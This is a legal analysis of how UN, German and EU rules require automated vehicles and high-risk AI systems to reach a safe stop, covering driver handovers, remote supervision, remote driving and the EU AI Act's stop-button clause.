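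Respondents also disagreed about the ten seconds. The Department had asked whether this was fast enough for obeying a police car that signals from behind, and 44% said no, against 26% who said yes. Many of the critics thought ten seconds too long, because the police might be warning of immediate danger. Several thought it too short for a safe handover, and a few suggested 12 to 20 seconds instead. Both complaints are reasonable, since a longer wait gives the driver more time to understand the traffic but also means the system must keep driving for longer after it has requested a takeover.

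### Higher speeds

The Department also asked whether Britain should allow the system at up to 70 mph (113 km/h) if the manufacturer declared it safe at that speed. The car could still have stopped in its lane, but no longer only in the slow traffic that made such a stop tolerable.

A driver who comes upon a stationary car, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 185 metres from 130 km/h. Rain, darkness or a bend in the road could easily hide a stopped car until it is too late to stop from the higher speed.

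Of those who replied, 41% opposed the proposal and 37% supported it. Nine of the twelve insurance companies opposed it. Several respondents pointed out that the system could not change lanes, particularly during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Supporters thought a 60 km/h limit would be too restrictive. Vehicle manufacturers also wanted higher speeds, but preferred to get them by amending the UN regulation. PACTS, a road safety council that advises the British Parliament, accepted the system in slow motorway traffic, opposed it at higher speeds, and wanted the driver to remain in charge throughout.

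Insurance Times (2021) reported that on 28 April 2021 the government announced that it could legally define these systems as self-driving, despite the insurers' concerns. A model would qualify only if it had type approval and there was no evidence against its ability to drive itself. The government also consulted on new wording for the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft told drivers to stay in the driving seat and not to become so distracted that they could not take back control.

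APIL, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, objected that such wording gave a false sense of security by suggesting that the system needed no supervision. Misuse could then force the system to disengage and stop in a motorway lane. The government had clarified what the driver should do, but the manoeuvre that followed if the driver didn't do it stayed the same.

### What the 2022 amendments changed

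The amended regulation allows a manufacturer to set a maximum speed above 60 km/h, up to a limit of 130 km/h, only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The rule on where to stop also changed, and the car must now aim for the place that reduces risk as far as achievable given traffic, weather and any failures. Possible places include the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the area beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. If the hard shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across its marking.

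To change lanes, the car must have sensors that cover the front, sides and rear, no failure that would make the change unsafe, and enough free space in the other lane. It may change lanes while coming to a stop only if this reduces the risk to the people in the car and to others. It must also wait three seconds after starting the stopping manoeuvre, unless the hard shoulder is about to end, for example, or the change would be no more critical than an ordinary one. During the change, the indicators replace the hazard lights, which come back on afterwards.

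The amended regulation allows smaller gaps when the car changes lanes during a stop than in ordinary driving. The system has to consider how hard a vehicle approaching in the target lane would need to brake, and aims to keep this to 3.0 m/s² in an ordinary lane change and 3.7 m/s² during a stop. The distance left between the two vehicles must be at least what the automated car travels in one second, or in half a second if it is moving towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane during a stop.

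These values give the smallest acceptable gap. If *v* is the automated car's speed, *Δ* the speed at which the other vehicle is catching up, *B* the delay before that vehicle brakes, *A* its braking rate and *C* the time gap that must remain, the gap has to be at least

*Δ × B + Δ² / 2A + v × C*.

An automated car travelling at 100 km/h may need to move into a slower lane where another car is approaching from behind at 130 km/h. If the other driver has been able to see the automated car drifting sideways for a second, the rules allow a delay of 0.4 seconds. The gap must then be about 43 metres for an ordinary lane change and about 27 metres for one made during a stop. If the automated car has already slowed to 60 km/h, the gap needed during a stop rises to about 67 metres.

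Slowing down early therefore makes it harder to reach the shoulder. Under the regulation, the system must reduce its speed before a lane change where that lowers the risk, for example to match the speed of traffic in the target lane. A car that needs to cross two busy lanes may do better to keep moving for a while than to brake at once.

For fast systems, the amendments partly met the main British objection. A system limited to 60 km/h may still be able to do nothing but stop in its lane. A faster system must be able to change lanes, but heavy traffic may leave no gap, the road may have no shoulder, or the failure that caused the stop may have disabled the sensors needed for the change. The car may then still stop in a live lane, and it may now do so from 130 km/h.

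### The cars

Few cars used these rules. Honda was the first to market a Level 3 car, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan from March 2021. Its system worked on congested motorways at up to about 50 km/h. Mercedes-Benz got German approval for its Drive Pilot in December 2021 and began selling it the following May in the S-Class and the electric EQS, with a limit of 60 km/h. In 2025 it released a version that could reach 95 km/h. BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in 2024, also with a limit of 60 km/h.

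Both German manufacturers announced in early 2026 that they would drop Level 3 because of high costs and low demand. By then, manufacturers had not introduced Level 3 or Level 4 systems in Germany on any significant scale, according to the Bundestag's research service.

The design of the regulation may help explain both reasons, though the research service does not make this connection. A Level 3 car has to monitor its driver, keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and stop by itself if the driver does not. Above 60 km/h it must also detect traffic behind it and change lanes. Buyers pay for all this equipment, but a system limited to 60 km/h lets them look away only in motorway traffic jams. Many would probably prefer a cheaper Level 2 system that works at normal speeds, even though they have to keep watching the road.

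The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the stop, because neither reason for it concerns a failed handover or a collision with a stationary car. But with so few cars in use, there has been little chance to see how often drivers fail to respond and what happens in the lane afterwards. The ten-second wait and the stop in the lane still rest mainly on experiments and engineering judgement.

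According to the studies and industry views that the research service reviewed, the largest obstacle to Levels 3 and 4 is a lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards, which keeps manufacturers from selling on a profitable scale outside Germany. For Level 3, the UN regulation harmonises only the requirements for approving the vehicle. Each country still decides whether the driver may read or watch a film, who pays after a crash, and whether it is an offence for the car to stop in a motorway lane.

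## 2021 to 2026: German and EU rules for vehicles without a driver

A vehicle without a driver may have nobody on board who could take over, so the fallback has to be a safe stop that the vehicle makes itself. Germany added this requirement to its Road Traffic Act in 2021 and set out the details in an ordinance in 2022. The EU adopted a regulation for driverless vehicles a few weeks after the ordinance took effect.

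In 2017 German lawmakers had left out the safe stop, partly because EU type-approval law gave them little room to write technical requirements. They had more room with driverless vehicles. In the bill for the new rules, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government pointed out that EU type approval always assumes a human driver. It therefore proposed German conditions for vehicles built to run without one, to apply until the EU harmonised the rules. Parliament adopted the bill with some changes on 20 May 2021, according to the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The Act took effect on 28 July, as noted in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), a draft of later rules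 on remote driving.

The Act covers vehicles that can drive themselves within a defined operating area, a set of public roads that an authority has approved for them. § 1d contains the definitions, § 1e the technical conditions and § 1f the duties of the people involved. The Technical Supervision is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres for it. § 1e requires the vehicle to be able to drive without this person constantly monitoring it, so it has to detect and report its own problems.

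### What counts as the risk-minimal state

The government's bill defined the risk-minimal state as one that gave other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety, with due regard for the traffic situation. The definition did not mention a standstill or the people inside the vehicle.

The transport committee of the Bundestag rewrote § 1d(4). The vehicle now stops at the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights, either on its own or when the Technical Supervision tells it to. The aim is the greatest possible safety for the occupants, other road users and third parties, still with due regard for the traffic.

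In the bill, only the rule on system limits and faults had mentioned stopping and hazard lights. The committee moved both into the definition, so they became part of every risk-minimal state, whatever the cause. Under the earlier wording, a manufacturer might have argued that a vehicle that had lost its radio link was in a risk-minimal state while it was still moving slowly. The committee's wording rules this out. It also protects passengers, for whom the best place to stop may differ from the best place for other road users. For example, following traffic may easily avoid a vehicle stopped in the left-hand lane of a city street, but its passengers would have to get out between moving cars.

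The phrase "safest possible place" does not make clear whether the vehicle must reach the expected condition or only the attainable one, a question that also arises with the SAE definitions. If a shuttle's side sensors fail and it stops in its lane beside an empty lay-by, it has reached only the attainable condition.

### Six reasons to stop

§ 1e(2) requires equipment that can put the vehicle into the risk-minimal state by itself in six situations.

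The vehicle must stop if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. For example, if a delivery van blocks a narrow street with a solid centre line, most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and cross the line, but the vehicle may not do so on its own.

The vehicle must also stop when it reaches a limit of its system or when a technical fault impairs its ability to drive itself. To do this, it must be able to recognise its limits, which the same provision requires. The duty to stop doesn't help if the vehicle fails to detect that fog has blinded a sensor.

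The edge of the operating area is a legal limit. A diversion could direct a vehicle with no faults toward a road that it could handle but is not approved for, and the vehicle would have to stop before leaving the approved area.

The fourth reason is deactivation, which has to end in a stop because a driverless vehicle has nobody to hand the driving to. The government's bill allowed only the Technical Supervision to deactivate, but the Act as passed also allows passengers to do so.

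The vehicle must also stop when the Technical Supervision orders a manoeuvre that would endanger other people, when the radio link breaks off, or when somebody gains unauthorised access to the link. With a hacked link, the vehicle still receives commands but can no longer tell whether they come from the Technical Supervision.

### The stop comes before the question

For the blocked street, § 1e reverses the order of a Level 3 handover. The vehicle first enters the risk-minimal state, then proposes manoeuvres that would let it continue, such as crossing the centre line, and sends the Technical Supervision the data needed to judge them. If the Technical Supervision approves one, the vehicle carries it out itself.

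A slow answer is much less dangerous in this order, because the vehicle is stationary while it waits. If the Technical Supervision is dealing with another vehicle or has left the desk, the passengers lose time and the street stays blocked, but the vehicle does not drive into a situation it cannot handle.

The sequence is less strict for other problems that the vehicle cannot solve alone. Under § 1e(3), it is enough if the Technical Supervision can specify an alternative manoeuvre and the vehicle can perform it. The vehicle must be able to ask for the manoeuvre with "sufficient time reserve", a phrase the 2017 Act also uses for the warning to a driver. The provision does not require the vehicle to be stationary when it asks, so it could request help while approaching an obstacle. If no answer comes, however, the vehicle reaches a system limit and must stop under § 1e(2), which the 2017 Act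 did not require.

The Technical Supervision's own duties, in § 1f(2), begin mostly with a signal from the vehicle. In the government's bill, they are:

- to clear a proposed manoeuvre once the data allow an assessment of the situation;
- to deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle indicates the need;
- to evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures that road safety requires;
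- to contact the passengers without delay when the vehicle enters the risk-minimal state, and to take the measures needed to secure the traffic.

The duty to contact passengers addresses a problem that remains after a driverless shuttle stops. Passengers may want to get out into moving traffic, and somebody has to tell them whether to stay inside.

### A vehicle that must refuse an order

The vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the Technical Supervision specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger other road users or bystanders, the vehicle must enter the risk-minimal state instead of carrying it out. In a Level 3 car, by contrast, the driver can generally override the system at any time.

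The difference makes sense because a driver behind the wheel sees the road directly and feels the car respond, while the Technical Supervision may be many kilometres away and depends on what the vehicle transmits. If a cyclist rides into the gap after the last image the remote person saw, the vehicle's own sensors are more likely to detect the cyclist in time.

The vehicle must obey an order to deactivate without having to check it in this way, and then bring itself to a stop. The Technical Supervision can therefore always stop the vehicle but can make it move only if the vehicle's own check finds no danger. This works well if wrongly standing still is safer than wrongly driving on. For example, if the vehicle mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a child and refuses to drive on, the usual result is a delay.

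The rule is harder to defend when the vehicle has stopped somewhere dangerous. On a level crossing, for instance, an order to drive forward might save the passengers, but a false alarm about an obstacle would keep them on the tracks. The provision requires the vehicle to consider whether the ordered manoeuvre would endanger people, but not whether staying put would endanger them more. The vehicle must still follow the general rule to stop at the safest possible place, which weighs against stopping on the crossing, but that rule is of little use once the vehicle has stopped there.

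### Who ends the stop

The Act requires the vehicle to reach the risk-minimal state but contains little about how it leaves that state. Rules for leaving it are in § 14(3) of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), the ordinance on approving and operating these vehicles. Before ending the state, the Technical Supervision must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. The ordinance sets no time limit for the investigation, which might take a few seconds if a van is blocking the lane but could take much longer if the stop is unexplained.

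An unnecessary stop is a system error even if nobody was hurt, and an operator who documents such errors can find patterns in them. The Act also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data whenever the Technical Supervision intervenes or operation is disrupted, including the commands the vehicle received from outside.

If a defect caused the stop, the vehicle may not resume driving itself, and the Technical Supervision must take over the driving manually until the defect is permanently repaired. Here the ordinance does rely on a human, but only after the vehicle has stopped, when a delay in taking over no longer leaves a moving vehicle without control.

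The human supervisor is also much better prepared than the driver of a Level 3 car. The ordinance requires the Technical Supervision to have an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle and a clean enough record. Assistants need at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. They train at least once a year and take a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. The keeper of the vehicle must provide suitable rooms and computer systems.

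The government's bill assumed that private citizens would not own such vehicles in the foreseeable future. These duties make that likely, since few households could appoint an engineer to supervise the family car or carry out the inspection, including a test drive, that the ordinance requires every day before operation. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, makes the same complaint about private owners in its proposals, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). It also argues that a general degree does not show that someone can safely handle a particular driving system, and it wants companies as well as individuals to be able to act as the Technical Supervision.

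### Clearing the vehicle from the road

§ 14(3) of the AFGBV also requires the vehicle to be removed from the road space without delay if its risk-minimal state endangers the safety or flow of traffic. Removal takes priority over the investigation, which the Technical Supervision carries out afterwards from the stored driving data.

The rule implies that a state the law calls "risk-minimal" may still be too risky to leave in place. Again, it sets no time limit for "without delay". If a recovery truck takes forty minutes to reach a vehicle stopped in a live lane, the keeper may have done nothing wrong, even though traffic had to avoid the vehicle for all that time.

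Bitkom criticised this duty in February 2026, arguing that a stranded vehicle can sometimes be safe without leaving the road space and that immediate removal could cause avoidable logistical work. It proposed applying the rules for conventional vehicles, which may stay in the road space if they are lawfully and safely parked. The criticism of the wording is partly justified. If a shuttle blocks a lane, moving it to a parking bay ten metres further on should be enough, but the bay may still belong to the road space. The objection to immediate removal is weaker, because the duty applies only when the stopped vehicle endangers the safety or flow of traffic.

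The duty was already law when Bitkom objected to it. An Act of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance but kept the duty.

Other traffic rules fit a stranded driverless vehicle even less well. Bitkom lists the rule on broken-down vehicles among those that need adapting. That rule involves putting up a warning triangle, but an empty vehicle can only warn others with its hazard lights. Bitkom also says rules are lacking on how police and rescue crews at the scene should communicate with the vehicle or its Technical Supervision, and it suggests California's protocol as a model.

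### When the radio link fails

A lost link is the hardest case for a system that stops and then requests approval to continue. The vehicle stops because it would otherwise drive unsupervised, but without the link it cannot send proposals to the Technical Supervision or receive approval. The Technical Supervision may also be unable to speak to the passengers unless there is a separate connection. If the link stays down, a person has to travel to the vehicle to move it.

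Bitkom points out that a vehicle's connection may drop for a moment when a network fails or the vehicle switches to another one. It says this happens regularly without affecting safety, and that even robust designs cannot rule it out completely. Yet the AFGBV requires the keeper to prove that deactivation and the approval of manoeuvres are possible "at any time" in the operating area, and the authority must withdraw its approval if this is no longer guaranteed. Bitkom therefore wants a clarification that a system meets the requirement if it performs continuously and has suitable backups.

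It is also unclear when a gap in the link triggers the duty to stop. On a literal reading of § 1e(2), even a one-second gap leads to a standstill and an investigation. On a more practical reading, the link has not broken off as long as a second network takes over. The practical reading seems better because frequent unnecessary stops create risks, but it needs a limit on how long a gap may last. Without a limit, each manufacturer has a reason to allow long gaps.

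### Remote driving

The Technical Supervision approves manoeuvres, and the vehicle carries them out. Since 1 December 2025, Germany has also allowed a person outside the vehicle to drive it, under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's remote-driving ordinance, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025). The ordinance expires on 30 November 2030. The law firm CMS, in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, describes it as a five-year trial.

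The remote driver is legally the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are required to. They must be in Germany, be at least 21 years old, have held a licence for at least three years and drive only one vehicle at a time. Remote driving therefore requires constant attention, which the 2021 Act does not demand from the Technical Supervision. The radio link also matters far more, because all steering depends on it.

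The ordinance normally limits the total delay on the link to 0.2 seconds. This is the time from the camera's recording of an image to its display on the remote driver's screen, plus the time from the driver's command to its arrival at the brakes or steering. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds without control by the driver.

If the delay rises, the remote driver has to slow down until the uncontrolled distance is no longer than it would have been at 0.2 seconds. With a delay of *t* seconds and an original speed *v*, the permitted speed is

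*v × 0.2 / t*.

A delay of 0.25 seconds reduces the permitted speed from 50 km/h to 40 km/h, and a delay of 0.4 seconds would reduce it to 25 km/h. As the delay grows, the permitted speed approaches zero. If the link drops, commands never arrive, and the only speed consistent with the formula is zero.

But the remote driver cannot bring about that standstill, because the command to brake would have to travel over the same link. At 50 km/h the vehicle covers almost 14 metres in each second without a connection. The ordinance closely follows the Road Traffic Act in defining the risk-minimal state as a standstill at the safest possible place with hazard lights on. The vehicle may reach this state by itself or when the remote driver triggers it. Only the first is possible once the link has dropped, so a remotely driven vehicle needs some automation of its own, even if a human does all the ordinary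 driving.

The quality of that stop depends on the vehicle's equipment. A vehicle built for remote driving need not be able to drive itself, so it may be able to brake in its lane but not reach a lay-by. The definition requires the safest possible place, but such a vehicle may have few places available to it. To make a dropped link less likely, the ordinance requires backups for the data transmission. Each keeper must also commission an independent study of the effects on road safety and on the remote driver, with a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration.

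### The EU regulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets technical requirements for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between two hubs, and cars that park themselves in a suitable car park. The Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, but the comparison with German law below uses the original text of August 2022.

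The EU regulation's definition of the minimal risk condition is almost identical to ISO's and, unlike the German definition, does not mention where the vehicle should stop. Under the regulation's requirements for the manoeuvre, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. As under the UN lane-keeping regulation, the vehicle aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² but may brake harder after a severe failure.

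The vehicle must perform the minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain or when a failure prevents it from driving. After an accident, it must aim to stop and then perform the manoeuvre. Passengers must have a way to request a stop. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes an operator, inside or outside the vehicle, the operator may also request one.

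Some of these vehicles have a driver's seat and can be driven manually as well as automatically. The regulation also lets them switch modes only at a standstill, which avoids the handover problem because the driver can take over without time pressure. The regulation therefore does not require monitoring of the driver's availability.

| | German Act and AFGBV | EU regulation, original text |
|---|---|---|
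| Person outside the vehicle | Always required | Only if the safety concept includes one |
| Lost radio link | The vehicle must stop | No express duty to stop, though the system must handle foreseeable connectivity problems |
| Dangerous order from outside | The vehicle must refuse it and stop | No express duty to refuse, but the system keeps control of the driving |
| Leaving the stop | The Technical Supervision investigates first | Self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone |
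| After a defect | The Technical Supervision drives manually until the repair | The system may resume once the cause has gone |

Vehicles can restart faster under the EU rule than under the German one. If a vehicle stops because of heavy rain, the EU rule lets it confirm by itself that the rain has ended and drive on. Under the German rule, a person must be involved before the vehicle restarts, which takes longer but offers some protection against a faulty system that wrongly passes its own checks. The EU rule seems sufficient for weather, but the German rule seems safer after an unexplained software failure, because the weakness that caused the failure may also affect the self-check.

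The EU regulation is also more specific about stops in bad places. After the manoeuvre, an operator may ask the stationary vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever abilities it has left. The vehicle must still do the driving itself, without the operator taking control. At that speed it would cover 50 metres in half a minute, enough to clear many junctions long before a recovery truck arrived. Manufacturers may also provide a manual mode for use after a stop. Anyone using a remote control for this must stand within ten metres and see the vehicle.

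German and EU rules can overlap, because the EU regulation leaves traffic law and operational safety to the member states. The Commission had planned to adopt, by July 2024, the requirements for approving unlimited numbers of driverless vehicles. In May 2026 the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag reported that EU type approval for Level 4 was still limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles, and that the Commission justified this partly by the small number of vehicles available.

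German experience with the stops is also limited. The research service found Level 4 test projects in public transport in many German cities, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis in 2026. But the AFGBV requires constant monitoring during tests by a Technical Supervision who is on site, where it must also be possible to override the system. Because a trained person is beside the shuttle when it stops, these tests provide little evidence of how long passengers would wait for a distant supervisor or how well that supervisor would judge the scene from camera images. Bitkom has asked for driverless tests before an operator receives approval for its operating area, arguing that only these can show how the procedures work with nobody on board.

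## 2021 to 2026: the safe state in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is a general law on artificial intelligence with a single clause on halting a system safely. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that allows it to "come to a halt in a safe state". This resembles the rules for driverless vehicles, except that a person has to trigger the stop. Article 14 has no equivalent to German law's list of six situations in which a driverless vehicle must stop by itself.

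Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, appoints the people who oversee it.

### How the safe state entered the text

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 required that the overseer be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button, but it did not require the system to stop in a safe state. A switch that cut the power would have met this requirement, whatever the system was doing at the time.

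The safe state appears in an opinion that the Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament (2022) adopted in September 2022. The rapporteur, the member who steers a text through committee, was Axel Voss of Germany. The committee wanted the stop to end in a safe state, "except if the human interference increases the risks" or would harm the system's performance, judged by the accepted state of the art. It gave no reason for the change, and the opinion does not show which member proposed it.

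The exception suggests the committee had noticed that stopping a system can make things worse, as when a car halts in a motorway lane. Requiring a safe state means the provider must make the stop harmless, and the exception would have excused the provider where that was impossible.

The committees on the internal market and on civil liberties then adopted a joint report, tabled on 22 May 2023 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). In June the full Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, summary of the vote). Amendment 319 (European Parliament, 2023) repeats the Legal Affairs Committee's wording, including a misplaced comma after "interrupt", so it almost certainly came from that committee.

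The final wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, keeps the safe state but drops the exception. This probably improved the law, because any stop reduces a system's performance to nothing, so an exception for stops that harm performance could have excused almost every provider. Without it, a provider whose system is dangerous to switch off abruptly has to find a safer way to switch it off. Providers still have some leeway, because Article 14(4) requires them to enable human oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate".

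### What the clause requires

Article 14(4)(e) resembles the third capability in Germany's 2017 Act, which lets the driver override the system or switch it off at any time. The AI Act adds that the stop must allow the system to halt in a safe state, but like the German Act it has no rule for a person who does nothing. If the overseer has fallen asleep or left the room, the provider still complies with the clause as long as the stop button works.

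The clause mentions the end state but none of the other things a system needs in order to stop without a person, and the Act does not define "safe state". A provider could borrow the meaning from functional safety, which works for a machine that is dangerous because it moves but helps little with software that affects people through decisions.

The clause also leaves some doubt about whether a stop is always necessary, because overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation "or" interrupt it. Read literally, this might allow a system whose work overseers can correct but which they cannot stop. That reading is weak, because the previous point, Article 14(4)(d), already lets overseers disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and the words about a stop button would add very little if a provider could ignore them.

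The AI Act's duty to stop using a system falls on the deployer and depends on somebody noticing a risk. The Commission's proposal required users who had reason to think that a system presented a risk to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor, and Article 26(5) of the final Act keeps a similar duty.

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. In 2023 the European Parliament also wanted providers to ensure that overseers were specifically told about this risk. Such a warning may help an overseer who checks outputs too quickly, but it can't help if nobody is checking them.

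Article 14 has a rule for missing human input in one case, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, so if neither responds, nothing should happen to the matched person. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely to use such software.

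This default works because the software only makes a suggestion, which staff can ignore without immediate risk to the person concerned. A car at the edge of its operating domain is already moving, so doing nothing is not safe. Article 14(5) also restricts what the deployer does with a match, but doesn't require the software to stop searching for more matches.

### Whether fail-safe plans fill the gap

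Article 15 of the AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, comes closer to describing a system that stops itself. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This robustness may be achieved through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

The Commission's proposal already mentioned these plans and required systems to be resilient. In its June 2022 opinion, the Industry Committee of the European Parliament (2022) changed the resilience requirement to "as resilient as possible", but made technical and organisational measures mandatory. It left fail-safe plans optional. Parliament adopted this wording a year later, and the Act kept both changes.

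The Legal Affairs Committee worked on Article 14, which covers the human's stop button, and proposed no change to Article 15, which covers the system's own protection against faults. The Industry Committee did the reverse. This division may help explain why neither article covers an overseer who fails to press the button, although the lead committees and the later negotiators could have connected the two articles.

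Article 15(4) arguably covers this case anyway. The faults it names include those in the system's environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". An overseer who ignores an alarm could count as such a fault, and the system would then have to be as resilient to it as possible. But the provider can choose the measures, such as sending the alarm to a second person or making it louder, and Article 15(4) does not oblige it to make the system stop.

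Recital 75 describes something much closer to a minimal risk manoeuvre. One technical solution it gives as an example is a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its own operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. The system acts without waiting for a person, and the boundaries resemble a car's operational design domain. A provider could treat a lack of human response as an anomaly, for example by making a credit-scoring system stop if nobody had reviewed its decisions for a day.

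A recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but it can't create a duty that isn't in the articles. Recital 75 also presents the mechanism as only one option. The recital shows that a self-stopping system would fit the purpose of Article 15, so a provider who built one could cite it. An injured person would struggle to use the recital to prove that the provider had to build one.

A better argument for a duty starts from Article 9, which requires the provider to run a risk management system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a system can cause serious harm within minutes and its overseers work alone at night, it's hard to call an overseer's absence unforeseeable. The provider may then find that only an automatic stop makes the remaining risk acceptable.

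Under the AI Act, the duty to build in a safe stop would come from the assessment of the particular system, so two providers of similar products could reach different conclusions and both believe they had complied. The UN lane-keeping regulation requires every manufacturer to build the stop and sets the minimum wait before it at ten seconds.

### Why most vehicles fall outside Article 14

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the EU laws listed in Annex I and must be checked by an independent body.

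Annex I has two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product's own law. Section B lists the laws on cars, aircraft, railways and some other products, and very little of the AI Act applies directly to these products. Under Article 2(2), as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), the provisions that apply are mainly the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real-world conditions and the final provisions. Articles 14 and 15 are not among them.

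The AI Act's high-risk requirements are meant to apply to vehicles indirectly. The Act amends the EU's vehicle approval laws so that the Commission must take these requirements into account when it adopts new detailed rules under those laws, without interfering with the existing system of approval and enforcement. Taking a requirement into account is a weaker duty than complying with it, and the Commission might reasonably conclude that a shuttle that already has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre needs no further rule about a stop button.

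According to Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a record of his amendments, Voss proposed adding the two EU laws on medical devices to the list of laws under which the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account, but both laws stayed in Section A.

The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B. The clause would have been comparatively easy to apply to machinery, because engineers have long designed safe states for machines such as presses. The Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, and these may include the safe state again. For the remaining products in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law protects people at least as well, and it may limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply in those cases.

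As a result, Article 14(4)(e) will apply directly to recruitment software but not to a driverless shuttle. Detailed rules cover when and where the shuttle must stop, while recruitment software has only the words "safe state", whose requirements are much less obvious in its case.

### Standards and the delay to 2027 and 2028

EU product laws often leave the definition of terms such as "safe state" to harmonised standards, which European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a provider who follows one of these standards meets the requirements it covers. A standard on human oversight could list acceptable safe states for different kinds of system, or at least set out a method for choosing one.

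These standards are late, and in the Omnibus the European Union gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. Providers therefore do not have to comply with Article 14(4)(e) yet.

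The rules do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly, and the Omnibus clarifies that having one unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt the whole model. If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment tool to a private employer in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version without a stop function that meets Article 14. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last, but it gives providers some reason to avoid redesigning the stop function.

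Official guidance so far covers other questions. The Commission should publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how providers of products under Annex I can combine the AI Act with existing product rules, mainly in risk and quality management. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's national AI supervisor, is devoted to Article 14. It can help providers prepare, but its interpretation does not bind authorities or courts elsewhere in the EU.

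ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification from 2024, concerns the controllability of automated AI systems, which is roughly whether someone outside a system can intervene in how it works. It covers observing a system's state and moving it into another, handing over control and the resources this takes, and uncertainty during the handover. This comes closer to the problem of a failed takeover than anything in Article 14. But the specification is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI system, so providers who use it still have to decide which state is safe for theirs. It is also not a harmonised European standard, so following it does not create a presumption that the provider meets the Act's requirements.

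### What a halted triage system leaves behind

Suppose an emergency department uses software to rank patients by urgency. A nurse notices that it keeps ranking older patients with chest pain too low, and she presses the stop button. Forty people are waiting in an order she no longer trusts, and more are arriving.

The provider must decide in advance what the button does to the list of patients. If the list stays on the screen, staff may go on following the faulty rankings. If it disappears, a patient the software rightly put first loses that place. If it is sorted by arrival time, the order is easy to understand but ignores how ill people are. In all three cases, the patients are safe only once somebody has assessed them again.

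How long this takes depends on the staff. If *N* patients are waiting, each assessment takes *s* minutes, *a* new patients arrive per hour and *n* nurses are free to assess them, the backlog clears after

*N × s / (60 × n − a × s)* hours.

In an invented example with 40 patients, three minutes for each and 12 arrivals an hour, one nurse needs five hours to clear the backlog, because new arrivals take up 36 minutes of every hour. Two nurses need about an hour and a half. If 20 people arrive each hour, a single nurse never catches up. The same button can therefore lead to a safe state in a well-staffed hospital and a dangerous one in a hospital that bought the software because it was short of nurses. Similarly, the safety of a car stopped in its lane depends on the traffic behind it.

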